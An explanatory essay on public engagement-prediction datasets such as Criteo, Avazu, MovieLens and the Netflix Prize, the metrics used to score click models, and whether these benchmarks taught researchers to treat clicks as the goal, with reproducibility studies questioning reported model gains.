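# Engagement prediction datasets and what they taught machine learning to optimize

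## Engagement prediction and the claim about its datasets

Engagement prediction is the task of estimating how likely a person is to click on, watch, like or otherwise react to an item, or how long they will spend on it. For example, a news site might have one free slot on its front page and three articles that could fill it. A model estimates that a particular reader will click on the article about the council budget with probability 0.04, the one about the flu outbreak with probability 0.06 and the one about the celebrity divorce with probability 0.09. The site shows the divorce article because it has the highest probability. The site hasn't asked the reader which article they would be glad to have read, and its choice doesn't take that into account.

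A recommender system is software that selects what to show people, including posts on social media, songs and films on streaming services, products in online shops and many of the advertisements around them. Researchers developed much of the machine learning behind these systems on public datasets, which are downloadable logs of what people clicked, watched or rated. One claim about this history is that working with these logs gave researchers techniques but also led them to treat the predicted click as the goal.

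### How a recommender works

A large platform cannot score every item it holds each time someone visits, so its software first gathers a shortlist of candidates. A model predicts several kinds of engagement for each candidate, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score. The software ranks the candidates by score, shows the top ones, and logs what it showed and what the person did. Engineers then retrain the model on this log, which consists of reactions to the system's own earlier choices.

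The social network X has put the code behind its "For You" feed online, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (August 2026). X says the feed draws posts from the accounts a user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. One neural network predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. The company, then still called Twitter, had released an earlier version in 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported one data scientist's reading of the ranking formula. In that reading, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. Suppose a pleasant post has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance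 of a retweet and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Leaving out the author's answers, it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.02 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.174. A post that starts arguments, with chances of 4%, 1% and 2%, scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57, so it ranks higher despite being a fifth as likely to get a like. Somebody at the company chose the weight of 27, and it does not depend on how accurate the model is.

*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) gives the textbook form of the problem. For a user u, the system recommends the item i with the highest value of a utility function f(u, i), and algorithmic research consists of defining or learning f. The definition does not specify what utility is. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, used ratings. It predicted how a user would rate unread items and recommended those with the highest predictions. A rating is explicit feedback, a judgement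 the user gives on purpose. Research has since moved towards implicit feedback, which is preference inferred from behaviour such as a view or a purchase. These data usually have a 1 wherever the user did something and a blank everywhere else, and a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item.

Ratings and clicks are both proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of the real goal. A rating is closer to that goal because it is a user's answer to a question about the item.

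### How researchers score the predictions

Offline evaluation means setting aside part of a log of past impressions (occasions when a system showed someone an item), training a model on the rest, and checking the model's predictions against the part set aside. A student with the log and a laptop can do this without any live users. But the log contains no reactions to items the old system didn't show. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning live users to different versions of a system and comparing what they do, but only someone with access to a running service can run one. The company also still has to choose what to measure, and if it counts clicks, a live test only measures the same proxy better.

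Two numbers dominate the offline scoring of click models. Log loss is a penalty on predicted probabilities that grows as they depart from what happened. For N impressions, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ the predicted probability,

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ].

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one:

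AUC = (pairs with the clicked example on top + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all clicked–unclicked pairs).

Here are five invented ad impressions. The last column shows whether the person thought, a day later, that the ad had been worth seeing. A click log would not contain this information.

| Impression | Predicted p | Clicked | Log-loss term | Worth seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | yes | −ln 0.60 = 0.511 | no |
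| B | 0.40 | no | −ln 0.60 = 0.511 | no |
| C | 0.30 | yes | −ln 0.30 = 1.204 | yes |
| D | 0.20 | no | −ln 0.80 = 0.223 | no |
| E | 0.10 | no | −ln 0.90 = 0.105 | no |

The terms add up to 2.554, so the log loss is 2.554 ÷ 5 = 0.511. Nearly half of it comes from C, where the model predicted that a click was unlikely but the user clicked. The AUC compares each of the two clicked impressions with each of the three unclicked ones, which gives six pairs. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but not B, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.833.

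Log loss can get worse while AUC stays the same. For example, halving every prediction preserves their order, so the AUC is still 0.833, but the log loss rises to 0.696. That is worse than the 0.673 one would get by always predicting the average click-through rate, 0.40. An advertising platform that charges per click multiplies each bid by the predicted probability to estimate what an ad will earn, so it needs accurate probabilities. A page that sorts articles by a single prediction only needs the order to be right.

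If we score the same predictions against the last column, the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Only C was worth seeing, and the model ranks it above D and E but below A and B, so two of the four pairs are in the right order. Neither formula can show that the label is the wrong one. Castells and Jannach also list binary cross-entropy, another name for log loss, among the loss functions that training minimizes. So researchers often use the click column both to train the model and to grade it.

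### The hidden curriculum

The idea that people could pick up a goal from a grading scheme comes from the study of schools. The American psychologist Philip Jackson gave up testing children in experiments to observe them in classrooms. In *The Daily Grind*, the opening chapter of *Life in Classrooms* (1968), he estimated that a child spends about seven thousand hours in class before junior high school, and examined what pupils learn from the way classrooms run, apart from spelling and arithmetic. They learn to wait, to work alone in a crowd and to live under constant evaluation. They also have to find out how the classroom's reward system works and use that knowledge to get more rewards. Some of their methods are dubious. Jackson considered feigning interest in a discussion, or raising a hand to claim that unfinished homework was done, the same kind of act as copying an answer in a test.

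Jackson called all this the hidden curriculum. Martin (1976), in *What Should We Do with a Hidden Curriculum When We Find One?*, defined it as what people learn in a setting without anyone openly intending that they should. The setting need not be a school, and Martin mentions hospital internships and basic training in the army. But the definition covers only what people learn, so traffic jams caused by a school are a side effect and not part of any curriculum. Cornbleth's encyclopedia entry *Hidden Curriculum* gives an example close to machine learning. When a school tests reading and mathematics more often than science, pupils learn which subjects matter, whatever the school claims in its prospectus.

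A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed test and an agreed score. Researchers use it to practise predicting a label, and along the way they may also learn which label counts as success. Hardt and Recht (2021) argue in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that any dataset is part of the formulation of a problem and settles, mostly without discussion, what practitioners end up solving. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, describe benchmarks as the way researchers coordinate on shared problems and measure progress. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), researchers often adopt an accepted benchmark without questioning its assumptions, and the development of algorithms slowly becomes tied to its measure of success. A doctoral student who spends three years lowering the log loss on a click log will learn a good deal about modelling, but may also come to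 believe, without any supervisor saying so, that improvement means a lower log loss on clicks.

In at least one well-documented case, a shared test changed how a field behaves. In the 1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, had a standards institute create common speech datasets and graded the agency's speech recognition programme on them. Hardt and Recht quote a recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. This supports the idea that benchmarks shape researchers' habits. But the datasets were also a tool for getting what a sponsor wanted, which complicates the claim that datasets are a cause in their own right.

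The analogy with a hidden curriculum needs some care. Whittaker points out in *‘Alone in a Crowd’* (2024) that the word "hidden" leaves open from whom the thing is hidden and whether anybody is hiding it. In a click dataset, the label is visible, but its status as a goal goes unexamined. Craig and Flores report in *Fifty years of life in classrooms* (2020) that Jackson came to dislike the term because other writers had turned it into an accusation of deliberate miseducation. The claim about datasets does not assume any such intent.

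Cornbleth makes the more troublesome point that many pupils become good at "playing school", going along for the grades without adopting the school's values, and that the evidence of specific effects on individual pupils is sketchy. Researchers can treat benchmarks the same way. Someone may pursue a better AUC because it helps get papers into conferences, while privately thinking clicks are a poor guide to anything. The claim is therefore better read as being about which systems people build and what they count as an improvement than about what they believe.

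### The claim and its rival

The claim is that researchers learned from public engagement datasets to treat predicted engagement as the goal, that systems built this way produce results their users do not endorse, and that the same habits carry into training language models on human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a model of human preferences, which developers fit to recorded human judgements, such as a choice between two answers.

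The argument that optimizing for engagement produces unwanted results relies on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. When editors write headlines without thinking about clicks, the headlines that attract more clicks may well belong to better articles. But a system that searches thousands of headlines for the highest predicted click rate will also find ones that score well for other reasons, such as a withheld name or a false promise, and writers will supply more of them. A system can optimize hard and do little damage when the measure nearly matches the purpose, as when someone looks up a song and plays it to the end. The law doesn't specify how quickly a measure degrades, so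 how far it diverges from the purpose on a real feed has to be measured.

The rival explanation is that firms had an obvious reason to predict whether people would click and stay, because they earn money when people do, and had their own logs to work from. On this view, they would have built the same systems even if no university had ever seen a click log. The public datasets would then be a by-product, since companies released many of them with labels that already mattered to their business.

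Revenue maximization explains less than it seems to, though it is a strong rival explanation. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that optimizing content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings. A subscription service needs people to renew, and current recommender designs struggle with outcomes that far off. Services that live on advertising often use separate recommenders for content and ads, with different objectives. Some operators, including news publishers, may not intend to make money from recommendation at all. A profit motive alone therefore doesn't explain why engineers predict the next click. Habits learned from benchmarks could help explain it, as could convenience, since clicks arrive within seconds, are easy to record and come in enormous numbers. Stray and colleagues ask what social media recommenders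 should optimize if not engagement, and a team without a good answer will probably keep using the engagement labels it already has.

Martin advises tracing a hidden curriculum both from the thing learned back to the setting and from the setting forward to what it produces. If companies were already running click models before the public datasets appeared, the objective cannot have come from the datasets, though they may still have spread it and made it respectable. Groups with no commercial motive provide better evidence than dates. Revenue does not easily explain why a university group or a public broadcaster that gains nothing from clicks would still count a better click prediction as a better recommender. Changing the label offers another test. If researchers given a dataset of considered judgements start optimizing for them, then datasets do steer the work. Companies can be tested when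 engagement no longer tracks long-run profit. A firm that promptly replaces clicks with something that predicts renewals is following its incentives, whereas one that keeps clicks at its own expense is following habit or convenience.

Evidence of harm does not show why engineers chose to optimize engagement. An experiment might prove that an engagement-ranked feed gives people posts they would rather not have seen, but the result would be the same whether engineers learned that objective from a benchmark or adopted it to raise revenue. The cause matters for the remedy. Martin observes that anyone who does not know the source of a hidden curriculum can only put up with it or abolish the whole setting. Better datasets with better labels should help if the datasets are the source, but they will change little if the source is revenue.

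Language models raise the same difficulty. A click model and a model of human preferences may share their mathematics even if neither field influenced the other, because fitting a model to recorded choices is an obvious approach. Showing that a habit carried over would require finding people, code or measures of success that moved from one field to the other, or developers who treated a user's reaction as the goal when they had a better signal available. A chatbot company that wants users to return could adopt the same practice without having heard of any of the datasets.

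## What the public datasets record and reward

Most public engagement datasets are large tables with one row per event. In 2014 Criteo, a French advertising company, released such a table for a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each row represents one ad Criteo displayed. The first column holds a 1 if the person clicked and a 0 if they didn't. The next 13 columns hold numbers, mostly counts, and the last 26 hold categories, which Criteo had converted into meaningless codes. The training rows cover seven days of traffic, about 45 million ads according to FastML's *Vowpal Wabbit eats big data from the Criteo competition for breakfast*. Contestants competed for the lowest log loss on the following day's ads. Criteo had also removed many of the unclicked rows, so about a quarter of the ads in the file got a click, far more than in live traffic.

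Criteo did not explain what the columns mean, so an outsider could not tell from a row whether the ad was for running shoes or a payday loan. Avazu, a mobile advertising company, held a similar contest a few months later with ten days of clicks, and it also replaced most of the fields with codes. Zhou and Yan (2015), in *Avazu Click-Through Rate Prediction*, the slides from their entry, inferred that column C14 identified the ad and C17 its ad group, but they still could not see the ad itself. A researcher who wanted to judge whether an ad had been worth showing would have had only the click as evidence.

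The table below sets these two logs beside other well-known public datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Who logged it, and how people came to the items | Official score | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, from 1998 | Star rating | University of Minnesota; volunteers rate films they look up or that the site suggests | None | The viewing itself; films the site showed and the user ignored |
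| Netflix Prize, 2006 | One to five stars | Netflix; customers chose which films to rate | Root mean squared error | Whether the customer finished the film; opinions of unrated films |
| Criteo, 2014 | Click | Criteo; its own system chose the ads | Log loss | Opinion of the ad; ads not shown |
| Avazu, 2014 | Click | Avazu; ads placed in mobile apps and sites | Log loss | Opinion of the ad; ads not shown |
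| Taobao user behaviour, 2017 traffic | Page view, favourite, basket, purchase | Alibaba; shoppers searched or followed recommendations | None | Products shown and ignored; regretted purchases |
| MIND, 2020 | Click on a headline | Microsoft News; articles displayed on its homepage | AUC and ranking scores | Reading time; opinion of the article |
| Twitter RecSys Challenges, 2020 and 2021 | Like, reply, retweet, retweet with comment | Twitter; posts for users' home timelines | Cross-entropy and precision–recall scores | Posts read with interest but without a reaction; regret |
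| KuaiRec, 2022 | Share of the video watched | Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app; nearly every user in the core table saw nearly every video | None | Whether the viewer was glad to have watched |
| KuaiRand, 2022 | Twelve reactions, including play time, likes and a "hate" button | Kuaishou; the app slipped random videos into normal feeds | None | Whether the viewer was glad to have watched |
| Yambda-5B, 2025 | Listening, like, dislike | Yandex, a Russian technology company; a flag marks tracks its recommender chose | Ranking scores | Later opinion of the time spent |

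Star ratings and dislike buttons give people some way to show disapproval. In the other logs, a click produces the same row whether the person felt cheated or delighted. The logs also lack reactions to items that people never saw, and companies have done more about this gap than about regret. In 2017 Criteo sponsored a second challenge, which addressed this gap. The announcement, AIcrowd's *NIPS '17 Workshop*, calls click prediction a standard regression problem because the log records the right answer for every displayed ad. But when Criteo's system displayed a product and nobody clicked, the log can't show whether another product would have done better.

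Kuaishou addressed the same problem with two datasets. The core of KuaiRec is a table of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with over 99% of the cells filled, so researchers can compare a model's choice with how the user responded to almost any alternative. For KuaiRand, the app inserted randomly chosen videos, which removes the existing recommender's influence on what people saw. Both are improvements, but neither changes the goal, since a researcher can correct for unseen items and still predict watch time. Learning what viewers thought of the time they spent would require a different label.

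Criteo was still releasing new click logs in 2025, when it published a sample of 100 million ad impressions from 30 days of live traffic in the Chrome browser, with a companion paper on more private forms of advertising. Each row is again one displayed banner.

### From stars to behaviour

The two oldest datasets in the table, MovieLens and the Netflix Prize data, did ask people for their opinion. In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 customers. The score was root mean squared error, or RMSE. For N ratings, with rᵢ the number of stars a customer gave and r̂ᵢ the prediction,

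RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² ].

Netflix's software scored 0.9525 on the test ratings, and the winning team reached 0.8567 in 2009.

A low RMSE doesn't guarantee a good list of recommendations. Suppose a customer would give film X five stars and film Y four. One model predicts 4.4 for X and 4.5 for Y, so its errors are 0.6 and 0.5 and its RMSE is 0.55. Another predicts 4.0 and 3.0, with an RMSE of 1.0. The first model has the better contest score but ranks the two films in the wrong order. In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-N Recommendation Tasks* (2010), Cremonesi, Koren (who had been on the winning Netflix team) and Turrin found that improvements in RMSE often failed to produce better lists.

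Researchers had other good reasons to leave rating prediction behind, none of which depended on equating watching with satisfaction. Most people rate very little of what they watch or buy, while every visit leaves clicks. The ratings that do exist are a skewed sample, because people mostly rate films they chose to see. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), two Netflix engineers, wrote in *Netflix Recommendations* that the final winning blend had not been worth the engineering effort to deploy, and that the move to streaming let the company observe whether a member watched a video fully or only in part.

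Some researchers then used rating datasets as if they were logs of behaviour. *BPR* (Rendle et al., 2009) introduced a method that trains a model to rank items a user interacted with above items they didn't. Its test on the Netflix data removed the star values, so the task became predicting whether a customer would rate a film at all. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He et al., 2017) did the same to MovieLens, counting any rating as a positive example. Even a one-star rating therefore trained the model to recommend more films like that one.

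A gentler conversion uses a threshold. Suppose a user gives film A five stars, B four and C one, and has never heard of D. With a threshold of four, A and B become 1s and C is dropped. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rating below the threshold doesn't become a negative example. C and D are both blank in the data the model receives. The remaining films are ones the user liked, so it would be unfair to call every such dataset an engagement dataset, but the record of what the user disliked is lost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a similar practice in music, where researchers typically reduce play counts to a yes or a no.

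Mancino and colleagues examined 517 papers from 2001 to 2024 and recorded how the interaction data in each was prepared before training. Converting feedback to yes/no values made up 14.9% of the recorded operations, third behind removing users with few interactions (28.1%) and removing items with few interactions (25.3%). The exact frequency is uncertain because the preparation steps were unclear in 39% of the papers.

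Activity filters affect which people a model learns from, because they remove users who tried a service twice, disliked it and left. Some datasets apply such a filter before release. The standard MovieLens releases include only people who rated at least 20 films, and Microsoft sampled the users in MIND from those with at least five clicks in six weeks. Researchers filter this way because a model can't learn much from two data points, but the filter means the model learns mainly from people who kept using the service.

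Evaluation measures changed along with the labels. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed 50 papers from a conference track devoted largely to repeating earlier experiments. The most common measures were recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top few recommendations, and nDCG, which gives more credit when those items rank higher. Error measures such as RMSE had become uncommon.

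A university runs MovieLens and earns nothing from clicks, so it is the kind of noncommercial case the first section suggested examining. Yet researchers who had its star ratings often chose to predict interaction instead. Revenue doesn't directly explain that choice. Habit may explain it, but researchers may also have wanted to avoid the weaknesses of RMSE or test methods built for logs without star ratings. The evidence for a learned habit is strongest where researchers counted one-star ratings as successes, because they could just as easily have set a minimum rating.

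### How often researchers use each dataset

Ratings still dominate recommender research when datasets are classified by the form in which they were released. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) collects figures from earlier reviews, which found a version of MovieLens in 40%, 50% and as many as 84% of the papers they examined. Amazon's product reviews, which also include star ratings, appeared in 35% to 42%. Said and Bellogín found that the most common dataset families in their sample were MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM, which records music listening.

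The survey by Mancino and colleagues gives the fullest breakdown. Their 517 papers used 270 different datasets a total of 1,497 times:

| Domain | Uses | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 361 | 25 |
| Online shopping | 263 | 54 |
| Video and short video | 45 | 20 |
| News | 27 | 13 |
| Advertising | 7 | 6 |

News, video and advertising together account for about 5% of the uses, though people worry most about engagement in these areas. Shopping adds many more behavioural logs, including Taobao's. The figure for advertising is low partly because the researchers started their search for papers from eleven surveys of recommendation methods, none of which was about click-through prediction.

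Criteo and Avazu are standard datasets in click prediction research, as MovieLens is elsewhere. *BARS* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for recommender systems, reuses existing datasets such as Criteo's on the grounds that the community had implicitly agreed on them through wide use. These datasets could become standard this way without anyone having to argue that a click on a banner was the right thing to predict. *BARS* treats click prediction as the representative task for the ranking stage of a recommender, and mentions in a footnote that this stage may also involve predicting likes, reading time or watching time.

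Reviews of the field suggest that the click is firmly established as the label to predict. *User Response Prediction in Online Advertising* (2021) tabulates 23 neural models, of which 20 predict clicks and two predict conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that advertisers want after the click. In *Click-through rate prediction in online advertising*, Yang and Zhai (2022) classify models by how they predict clicks, using each model's complexity and the number of input fields it combines at once, such as hour of day and banner position.

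*Toward a benchmark for CTR prediction in online advertising* (Gao and Yang, 2025) compared models ranging from traditional statistics to large language models on three public and two synthetic datasets. Performance improved significantly from 2015 to 2016 and only slowly afterwards. The rapid improvement came just after the Criteo and Avazu contests, which fits the idea that public data attracted researchers. But researchers also began applying deep learning to click models in those years, which could explain the improvement by itself.

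Researchers have also changed the task while keeping the data. Avazu's contestants trained on ten days of data and predicted the eleventh, as a company would have to. A widely shared version, Hugging Face's *Avazu_x4*, splits the 40,428,967 labelled rows at random, with 80% for training and the rest for tuning and testing. A model can then be tested on ads shown in the same hour as ads it trained on. This makes models easier to compare but doesn't test how well they handle changing tastes and new ads.

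### The objection that there was no benchmark

*The Benchmark Lottery* contains an objection to the idea that benchmarks taught recommender researchers a goal. Most of the paper concerns fields that became too attached to a benchmark, but its passage on recommender systems describes a field without a shared one. Even popular datasets such as MovieLens generally had no standard test split, metric or method of evaluation, and academics had made little use of the Netflix data. In one example, the ranking of the same methods changed when researchers switched from hit ratio (the share of users for whom a held-out item appears in the top few recommendations) and nDCG to recall. Without a standard, researchers could pick a setup that favored their model, perhaps without realizing it, and the field could seem to progress when it hadn't.

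Mancino and colleagues found that 46.1% of 270 datasets appeared in only one paper. *Robust Recommender System* (2023) reports nearly the same proportion among papers on robustness. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues still complained that the field lacked a widely recognized benchmark. If no dataset had the authority of a standard test, it is hard to argue that any one of them shaped researchers' aims.

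Researchers disagreed mostly over how to split the data and which metrics to report. Hit ratio, recall and nDCG, in the form most papers use, all reward a model for ranking the items a user went on to interact with above the rest, so researchers can argue about which score to report without questioning what it counts. Their disagreement rules out the idea that a single dataset or contest, such as Criteo's, set the direction for all recommender research, but hundreds of separate experiments could still have shared a type of label.

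### Click prediction as a test of hardware

MLPerf is a set of tests in which chip makers and cloud companies compete to train a given model to a given quality fastest. Its recommendation task changed in the same way as the research. The first training round, in 2018, used the model from *Neural Collaborative Filtering* on a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings, with the star values removed. The target was a hit ratio of 0.635, meaning the model had to rank each user's held-out film in the top ten for 63.5% of users.

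This task was far too small to resemble the work of a commercial data centre. *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems* points out that most public datasets are far smaller than those used in industry. In *Developing a Recommendation Benchmark for MLPerf Training and Inference*, Wu, Burke and colleagues (2020) wanted a test relevant to industry, because recommendation takes up a large share of the computing in big data centres. They needed a very large public dataset, and Criteo had one. In March 2015, Criteo had announced an extended version of its contest data, with over four billion rows and more than a terabyte in size, and called it the largest of its kind. The log covers 24 days, and Criteo says it is meant for benchmarking algorithms that predict click-through rates.

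From 2020, MLPerf's recommendation task was to train DLRM, a click model Facebook had published in 2019, on the Criteo log until it reached an AUC of 0.8025. At that level, the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one about four times in five. In 2023 the organizers switched to a newer model and an expanded version of the log, with a target of 0.8032.

MLPerf counts only the time taken to reach the target, so companies gain nothing by exceeding it, and the benchmark did not push anyone to maximize engagement. Its organizers wanted a realistic load on the machines, so they picked a task that resembled what large companies were already running. They did not need to believe that clicks measure the value of a recommendation. Still, their choice shows how completely click prediction had come to stand for recommendation in general, and it gave chip designers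 a reason to make this computation fast.

### Companies had click models first

Research from within a company had already linked clicks to satisfaction before any of the click datasets in the table existed, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, then working with Microsoft's search advertising data, published *Predicting Clicks* in 2007, seven years before the Criteo contest. A new ad has no history of clicks, so they estimated its click-through rate from features such as its wording and the page it linked to. They gave revenue as a reason for wanting accurate estimates, and also argued that showing people ads they prefer to click on improves user satisfaction.

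Microsoft researchers followed in 2010 with a description of the click model behind Bing's search ads. McMahan and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, explained how Google trained and maintained models for a system that handled enormous numbers of ads. Public data came later, from the same industry. OpenML (2014) hosts a sample of the log that the Chinese company Tencent supplied for the 2012 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest in which entrants predicted clicks on search ads. In 2013 the Chinese advertising company iPinYou held a contest in automated bidding, and published the data the following year. *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (2014) cites Microsoft's Bing model among its predecessors and states that a lack of data had seriously restricted research on advertising, especially in universities.

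At first, methods also passed from companies to contestants. In the Avazu contest, Zhou and Yan used FTRL, an algorithm that McMahan and colleagues had described at Google. A team from National Taiwan University won the Criteo contest with field-aware factorization machines, which learn how pairs of input fields act together, and Criteo later used them in its own advertising system. Public datasets thus helped improve commercial click models, although the companies did not get the idea of predicting clicks from them.

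People outside those companies could still have learned the objective from the datasets. Doctoral students had few ways to work on ad clicks before 2012, but after 2014 they could download 45 million examples, already labeled according to the supplying company's definition of success. In July 2015 Criteo reported that a machine-learning course on the online platform edX was using its larger log, which made click prediction part of the curriculum.

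Hardt and Recht offer a reason why such data would appeal to researchers with no interest in advertising. They observe in their textbook that dataset makers often follow an intuitive sense of what is technically hard. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose creators wanted very many images and categories. The Criteo log is hard in ways that interest researchers, because it is huge and most of its categories are rare. A person could work on those difficulties for years without forming a view about banner ads. An objective could plausibly spread this way without anyone endorsing it, though the records of the datasets can't show what the people who used them came to believe.

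### Datasets that ask people what they thought

A few public datasets contain user responses that come closer to measuring satisfaction. In 2006 Yahoo asked 5,400 users of its music service to rate ten songs chosen at random. The random choice avoids the usual problem that people rate what they have already sought out, and most of those surveyed said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. In 2018 GroupLens, the Minnesota laboratory behind MovieLens, helped publish a survey in which only a few hundred users answered questions about particular films, including whether a film had broadened their tastes. In 2024 researchers working with MovieLens released data on what users expected of films they had not seen, so that others could compare those expectations with later ratings.

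None of the datasets that measure satisfaction has become a standard. Said and Bellogín list the datasets that appear together in at least three of the papers they reviewed: MovieLens, Amazon, LastFM, Gowalla, Yelp, BookCrossing, Epinions, Pinterest and Netflix. None of these is a survey of satisfaction. Researchers who study biased samples regularly use the Yahoo songs dataset, but they generally use its random ratings to check whether a statistical correction works and seldom study satisfaction itself.

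Public datasets rely on logs more than surveys partly because logs cost less to collect. A survey produces thousands of answers, while a log produces billions of rows, and the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Neural networks with millions of parameters need the larger source. Researchers also tend to reuse datasets from the papers they build on. Said and Bellogín found that people who repeat an earlier experiment often add models and metrics but mostly leave the data unchanged. This keeps results comparable but makes it hard for a new label to become widely used.

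The Amazon, Yelp and MovieLens datasets contain many millions of explicit opinions. But an Amazon review doesn't show whether a recommender led the buyer to the product, what else the recommender could have offered or whether the buyer would have found the product anyway. A dataset for training recommenders on people's considered judgements would need to link each judgement to a particular recommendation, and usually only the company running the service can collect that data.

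## Reruns of benchmark results and comparisons with live tests

Researchers who propose a new click model usually report that it beats earlier ones on Criteo, Avazu or both. If these gains were real and carried over to live services, then the field learned from the benchmarks how to build better models, whether or not clicks are a good goal. Several groups have checked the gains, some by rerunning published models under equal conditions and others by comparing offline scores with live tests.

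### Twenty-four click models under the same conditions

In *BarsCTR*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021) retrained 24 click models, from a 2007 logistic regression to 2020 neural networks, on the Criteo and Avazu logs. They used the same random data split and preprocessing for every model. They tried an average of 73 configurations per model, varying the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers). In all, they ran more than 7,000 experiments, which took over 12,000 GPU hours.

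Most of the newer models consist of an ordinary neural network plus a component that combines input fields. The table gives the AUC of nine models beside the best figure Zhu and colleagues found for each in earlier papers.

| Model | Criteo, earlier papers | Criteo, retuned | Avazu, earlier papers | Avazu, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2007 | 0.7858 | 0.7934 | 0.7676 | 0.7775 |
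| Factorization machine, 2010 | 0.7933 | 0.8086 | 0.7793 | 0.7887 |
| Plain neural network, 2016 | 0.7993 | 0.8140 | none | 0.7928 |
| DeepFM, 2017 | 0.8085 | 0.8143 | 0.7836 | 0.7930 |
| DCN, 2017 | 0.8067 | 0.8144 | 0.7681 | 0.7931 |
| xDeepFM, 2018 | 0.8091 | 0.8143 | 0.7855 | 0.7933 |
| ONN, 2019 | 0.8123 | 0.8148 | 0.7513 | 0.7992 |
| FiBiNET, 2019 | 0.8103 | 0.8131 | 0.7832 | 0.7953 |
| InterHAt, 2020 | 0.7845 | 0.8104 | 0.7582 | 0.7882 |

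In the earlier papers, the plain network trailed xDeepFM on Criteo by almost 0.01, but the gap shrank to 0.0003 when both models were treated equally. Moving from logistic regression to a plain network improved the score by 0.0206, while models invented over the next three years improved it by at most another 0.0008. This agrees with Gao and Yang's finding that progress slowed after 2016.

The newer designs did better on Avazu, where ONN beat the plain network by 0.0064. The gaps also depend on the length of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each category inside a network. The table uses 16 numbers per category. With 40, the plain network fell 0.0032 behind xDeepFM on Criteo, and ONN's lead over it on Avazu narrowed to 0.0042. ONN also took about nine times as long as the plain network for each pass through the Avazu data. So some of the architectural progress was real,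 but it was smaller and took more computing time than the literature suggested.

The earlier figures were also a poor guide to how the models ranked. ONN's published score on Avazu was below that of logistic regression, yet it came first in the table's setting. Zhu and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies largely to differences in how each team split and prepared the data. They checked nine recent papers and found no released code for the older models used as comparisons.

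Unequal tuning can make a new model look better than an equally good older one. AutoInt+, a model from 2019, scored 0.8092 on Criteo with its published hyperparameters and 0.8134 after Zhu and colleagues retuned it for their split. If researchers tuned a new model of exactly the same quality to 0.8134 and compared it with AutoInt+ at the published settings, they would report an improvement of 0.0042, several times the real differences among the leading models. They might also believe the comparison was fair, since they used the settings that AutoInt+'s inventors recommended.

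Tuning doesn't explain the whole difference between the old and new columns, because Zhu and colleagues also improved the preprocessing. For example, an earlier version of the Avazu data kept a field with a different value in every row, which is useless for prediction. A year later, in the larger *BARS* project, Zhu and colleagues ran over 8,000 experiments with more than 70 recommendation models on six datasets, and again concluded that the effectiveness of many recent methods may be exaggerated.

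### Old methods with better settings

Research on recommendation lists had the same weakness. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for choosing a short list of items for each user. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They then compared these seven with carefully tuned simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items that similar users chose. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

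One of the six was a 2018 method called Collaborative Memory Networks. On data from Pinterest, it placed the held-out item in the top ten for 85.5% of users, against 86.5% for a tuned nearest-neighbour method. On data from Epinions, a review site, it placed the held-out item in the top five for 42% of users, against 54% when everyone was shown the five most popular items. The original paper did not include that comparison with popular items.

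Weak comparisons also spread from paper to paper. If one neural method beats a badly tuned older method, the next team may compare its model only with the first neural one. A series of papers can then report improvements while every model in it remains worse than a method from ten years earlier. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

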